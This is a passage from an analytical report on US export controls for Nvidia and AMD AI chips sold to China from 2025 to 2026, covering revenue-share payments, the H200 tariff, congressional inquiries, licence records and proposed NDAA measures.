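| MI308 sales to China, October to December 2025 | $390 million | $58.5 million |

These figures are calculations of what the companies would have owed, and it remains unclear whether either paid anything. Nvidia's annual report gives the revenue from the August licences but doesn't mention a payment on it. Even if both companies paid in full, the payments in the last two rows would total $67.5 million, about 6 percent of what one quarter of normal H20 trade would have produced.

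### Beijing's pressure on buyers

Chinese officials were discouraging H20 purchases while the US government was arranging to profit from them. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had questioned Nvidia over concerns that the chips could be tracked or switched off remotely, according to Fortune (2025). In August Bloomberg reported that China had told companies to avoid the H20. Qingyuan Lin, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, called this "a hard mandate" and told CNBC that the authorities were stopping some companies' additional orders.

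The Information, a technology news site, reported that Chinese regulators had ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend Nvidia purchases until a national-security review was complete. Those three companies had placed the $16 billion in H20 orders that spring, so suspending their purchases alone could remove most of the Chinese market for the chip.

Nvidia's sales fit these reports, but they do not show how much of the fall Beijing caused, because the US licences were limited too. Beijing had not closed the market to every American AI chip, however. Chinese customers bought six and a half times as much of AMD's chip in one quarter as they bought of the H20 in almost six months under the licences.

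H20 sales were weaker than both sides had expected. The senators had warned of a large transfer of computing power, but the licences led to only a small one. The administration gave up a security control that it had called necessary in April, and its 15 percent share of H20 sales could have brought in only about $9 million.

### The 25 percent tariff on the H200

Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, predicted in August 2025 that the arrangement would not last. But when Trump agreed in December to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to China, he asked for a higher rate of 25 percent, and this time the government gave the charge a legal form.

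On 14 January 2026 Trump signed Proclamation 11,002, which imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of a narrow group of AI chips, including the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The next day BIS issued a rule allowing case-by-case licences to sell such chips to China, provided an independent laboratory in the United States tests them first. A chip made in Taiwan therefore has to enter the United States, where the importer owes the tariff, before it can be sent to China. The tariff is a share of the chips' value at import, whereas the 15 percent payment was to be a share of sales revenue.

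Trump relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. This was an improvement on the August deal, for which the administration had named no tax law. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that a separate law on economic emergencies does not authorise tariffs, and observed that Section 232 does authorise duties.

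The Congressional Research Service nevertheless considers it debatable whether Section 232 covers this tariff. The proclamation cites America's dependence on foreign chips but exempts chips for US data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products, industry and public agencies. The tariff may therefore apply only to chips passing through on their way abroad, which would have no reason to enter the country if BIS did not require it.

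Supporters can reply that the tariff might apply to some chips for domestic use, and that a company could avoid it by making its China-bound chips in the United States. The first argument is weak because the exemptions cover most domestic uses. The second would be stronger if American factories were producing the H200 in large numbers.

The new route also weakens the administration's best answer to the Export Clause, because H200s leave for China from American soil, whereas H20s could go straight from Taiwan. A court could accept the word "tariff" and treat the charge as a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows, or it could look at the whole journey and treat the charge as a tax on goods in the course of export. The fee ban raises a similar question, since BIS left the 25 percent out of its licensing rule but required the step that triggers it. Dong argues that the government merely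 moved the collection point from the licensing office to customs. Her reading of how the scheme works is more persuasive, but the Congressional Research Service is right that nobody can be sure how a court would rule.

The tariff could raise little money at first. Nvidia received a licence in February 2026 for small amounts of the H200 but had earned nothing from it by its annual report. Howard Lutnick testified in April that no H200s had gone to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026). In August Nvidia still assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China when forecasting the following quarter.

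### The Wyden and Neal inquiry

On 12 November 2026 Ron Wyden of Oregon and Richard Neal of Massachusetts opened an investigation into the arrangement. They are the ranking Democrats on the Senate Finance Committee and the House Ways and Means Committee, which oversee taxes and tariffs. In a letter to Lutnick, they described the 25 percent charge as an apparently "unconstitutional export tax" that the administration had tried to disguise as a security tariff (Senate Finance Committee, 2026).

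They told the Commerce Department to preserve its records on Nvidia's licence applications, its communications with the company and the Section 232 investigation. The investigation records could matter most to the legal dispute, because the tariff loses much of its justification if the findings contain no reason to tax chips bound for China. Lutnick reportedly sent Trump the findings on 22 December 2025, two weeks after Trump announced the H200 deal, and the department had still not published them in March 2026.

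The immediate cause of the inquiry was a separate allegation about a Chinese executive close to Huang. The New York Times had reported that US intelligence officials believed the executive was passing information to Beijing, and according to other reports, Trump and Lutnick had been told. Huang had resigned by the time the inquiry opened, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Wyden and Neal also cited a report that Nvidia and Huang had directed at least $26 million to Trump's priorities, including the White House ballroom. The letter relies on press accounts for these serious allegations, and the case against the tariff does not depend on their being true.

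Wyden and Elizabeth Warren then wrote to Nvidia on 2 December, in a letter also published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026). They asked whether the company had used Singapore entities to hide sales to China, and whether its tax filings had misstated where it earned the money. They signed as ranking members and "incoming Chairs" of the Finance and Banking committees. As chairs, they will control the committees' hearings and be much better able to demand the records.

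## From letters to bills, September 2025 to December 2026

Letters could not force the administration to change course, so in the autumn of 2025 opponents of the chip sales turned to legislation. Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who had written to Jensen Huang with Elizabeth Warren in July, joined her in supporting the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act. On 9 October the Senate passed the act as part of its version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill to which members attach other measures because it passes every year.

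### The GAIN AI Act

The act would have required companies to offer advanced AI chips to US customers before selling them to China or another country under a US arms embargo. To get an export licence, a company would have had to certify that it had done so and that it had no backlog of US orders. The act would also have barred it from giving foreign buyers better terms.

This argument differed from the one the senators had made in July, because a chip that is dangerous in Chinese hands is still dangerous after an American company declines to buy it. Requiring Nvidia to offer chips to American companies first would also have done little to limit H20 sales, since those companies could buy faster Nvidia chips and had no reason to want a slowed-down one. The backlog condition was stronger, because if officials counted the waiting list for Nvidia's newest processors, they could have held up sales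 to China for as long as the shortage lasted.

The supply argument attracted support that the security argument had not. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon and Microsoft backed the bill. Both buy huge quantities of Nvidia chips and would have gained from priority. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve other countries, and that the bill addressed a nonexistent problem. The backlog showed that demand exceeded supply, but not that sales to China had made Americans wait longer.

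Nvidia lobbied against the act with White House backing, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Huang met Trump and Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2025. Four days later, House and Senate negotiators released a final defence bill without the act. Warren later said that Huang had "lobbied hard to kill those provisions" (Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Opening Statement at Jensen Huang Hearing*, 2026). The White House's opposition probably mattered at least as much as Nvidia's lobbying, because Republicans controlled both chambers.

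### The H200 decision and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December, the day after the negotiators released their text, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the US government. He excluded Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The H200's processor is as fast as the H100's and 6.7 times as fast as the H20's, and its memory is faster than either chip's. It is good at both training and inference, and it is well ahead of Huawei's Ascend 910C. The administration could therefore no longer argue that the chip on sale was weak, which had been its best defence of the July reversal.

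A group of Democratic senators called the decision a "colossal economic and national security failure". Warren and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to Howard Lutnick asking him to disclose the licences. Chris Coons, who had signed the July and August letters, already had a bill with Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican. It would have required the Commerce Department to refuse licences for 30 months for any chip more powerful than those China could already buy. The bill would have blocked the H200 but still allowed sales of the H20, which Coons had wanted to stop in July.

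BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026. The rule allows case-by-case review of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, and AMD's MI325X is just under the limit at about 20,900. Applicants must certify that the chip is in sufficient supply in the United States and that Chinese orders will not delay American ones. For each chip, the total computing power they send to China may not exceed half of what they sell to customers in the United States.

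Warren claimed that the rule borrowed from her bill. Its supply conditions resemble those in the GAIN AI Act, but the bill would have given American companies an offer they could accept, while the rule relies on the seller's certificate. The resemblance also shows the weakness of opposing chip sales on supply grounds, because once the administration had adopted a version of that argument, it could license a far stronger chip and say that American buyers had lost nothing.

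### The licence records

Warren and Meeks asked for the licence details in December 2025. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to release them on 19 November 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

Companies applied to sell 3,444,160 chips to China from December 2025 to May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868, or about a quarter. These figures come from a BIS summary dated 11 May, which J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) describes. The chips were Nvidia H200s and AMD MI325Xs, not H20s. Nvidia asked to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent in a single application, filed 11 days after Trump's announcement.

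| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| Other buyers | 607,868 | 69.1% |
| Total | 879,868 | 100% |

The four named companies are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, the former official whose analysis supports much of the senators' case, said it was "astonishing" that over 30 percent of the chips had gone to such companies. He questioned whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the licences, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a republished Reuters report. His percentage is correct for chips approved for sale, but he described them as "shipped". The companies' presence on the list makes the department's assurances about vetting harder to accept,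 though it does not show what they would do with the chips, since Alibaba and Tencent run very large consumer businesses.

The department answered that its January rule imposes "significant additional national security-related requirements". Nvidia said that the approvals covered "limited volumes". But even if every approved chip had been an H200, the weaker of the two models, their combined processing power would have equaled that of 5.9 million H20s, 4.5 times that of the H20 order that alarmed the chip's critics in 2025.

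Few of the chips seem to have arrived. As of May, BIS listed the licences as "Approved, not shipped". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Mast's committee in July that shipments had begun but were "very few". Reuters has since reported that several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s. If "several" means five, the total is about 50,000, less than 6 percent of the number approved. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

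On 3 December 2026 Warren said that Nvidia had "sold nearly a million advanced chips to China, including sales to Chinese military companies". Both parts of the statement match the licence records, but if she was relying on them, she mistook approvals for sales and counted AMD's chips as Nvidia's. Nvidia's H20 sales under Joe Biden may have reached that scale, but they needed no licence, so they would not support her charge that "Trump's Commerce Department cleared NVIDIA's exports". She could accurately have said that the department had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 chips.

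### Three measures for the 2027 defence bill

By July 2026 lawmakers were moving to put three export-control measures into the fiscal 2027 NDAA. Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). None of the three depends on whether American customers are short of chips, as the GAIN AI Act does.

Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act, which Banks champions in the Senate, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips. A provision backed by Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in data centres abroad.

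The ban would mostly turn existing policy into law, because Trump left Blackwell out of the H200 deal and the January rule's limits exclude it. Putting the policy in a statute would still matter, because the administration reversed its H20 policy within three months and could not reverse a statute that way. The 30-day review may be weaker than it sounds. Mast, who sponsored the House version, modelled it on Congress's review of arms sales. There, the president can veto a resolution blocking a sale, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Members would at least learn about licences before the chips left.

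Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsors the Chip Security Act, which would address smuggling by having the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a server in a known place. Even at the speed of light, a signal would take at least 25 milliseconds to travel from a server in Singapore to a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, and back. A faster reply proves that the chip is closer, but a slow one may be due to network delays, and a chip that is offline cannot reply.

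Ricketts and Chuck Schumer back the MATCH Act, which would restrict the sale and servicing in China of chipmaking machines from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. It would give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators softened the servicing terms from an outright ban to a requirement that companies get US permission to maintain restricted machines.

This measure addresses a weakness in the case against the H20. Critics of the sales relied on Huawei's inability to make enough chips, which will last only while China lacks the equipment to expand production. But the act depends on cooperation from allies, which former officials had expected the July reversal to damage. If the Dutch and Japanese governments comply only under pressure, they may be less willing to help with later controls.

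### What the measures would mean for the H20

As reported, none of the three measures would ban the H20, which belongs to the generation before Blackwell. Location checks would not stop a licensed sale, and controls on chipmaking equipment do not apply to finished chips.

Only the 30-day review could give Congress a say over the H20, depending on how the final text defines an advanced chip. A definition based on the 2023 limits would exclude the H20, but one that counted memory speed could include it. The package would leave the H20 and the H200 available under licence, although Warren, who supports all three measures, summed up part of it as "Don't send chips to China".

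### Industry objections

Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, wanted a defence bill without those provisions. He argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) that Congress should protect US technology without harming the AI chip industry.

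The immediate cost to Nvidia looks small. Faisal reports that the company has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. A ban on Blackwell-class sales would not affect sales of those chips. The industry's better argument is that it could lose customers to Chinese suppliers in later years because of the ban.

ASML has more to lose, since it expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China. Its machines need regular maintenance, so refusing permission to service them could reduce output at factories that already have them.

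Nvidia argued in August 2025 that building "kill switches" or hidden access into chips would give hackers a way in. That is a serious objection to remote shutdown, but a location check does not require the ability to turn a chip off. Nvidia weakened any claim that tracking is impractical on 30 November 2026, when it said it would require foreign companies that rent out AI computing power to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Tracking could still put off Chinese buyers, whose government had already asked Nvidia whether the H20 could be tracked.

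### From the September news conference to the December hearing

Schumer, Warren and New Jersey Democrat Andy Kim held a news conference on 23 September 2026 about Trump's meeting with Chinese president Xi Jinping. Democrats were pressing Trump on his dealings with Xi while the debate on AI export controls continued, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Mills reports that Warren wanted Trump to confirm that Huang would not be at the negotiating table. She later complained that Huang had been given "a seat at the table" for Xi's visit.

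Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. Reuters reported in *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) that the chip measures were still only being considered for the final text on 10 November.

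The inquiries into Nvidia followed reports of a relationship between Huang and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said on 12 November that Congress was moving towards a consensus on limiting chip exports to China. The timing suggests the scandal did more to win over Republican leaders than a year of arguments about chip performance, although Banks, Cotton and Ricketts had supported tighter controls long before.

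Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs it, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senators questioned Huang about smuggling and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Warren said some of Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up in a Shanghai data centre.

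*Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang conceded that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China but maintained that the company had complied with export controls. In his prepared remarks, he planned to make the narrower claim that Nvidia had not knowingly sold advanced chips to companies that diverted them to China, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Both statements can be true even if many chips reached China, and Cotton's bill is meant to close that gap. Smuggling is a separate problem from the H20 sales, which the government had approved.

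Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, the GAIN AI Act, and asked Huang how he could now say he was for it. The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

Scott first signalled his support for the chip bills that day, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Politico described them as measures that committee members "want included" in the defence bill. Faisal goes further, writing that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them and that Scott's was the last approval needed. Citing Bloomberg, he adds that the final text was expected within days. As of early December neither chamber had voted on that text, and negotiators had dropped the GAIN AI Act at the same stage a year earlier.

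If the measures are dropped again, they will expire with the current Congress and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, and Warren, as chair of the Banking Committee, could then bring chip bills to a committee vote without a Republican's agreement. Trump could still veto a separate chip bill, though the same restrictions would be harder to veto as part of the defence budget.
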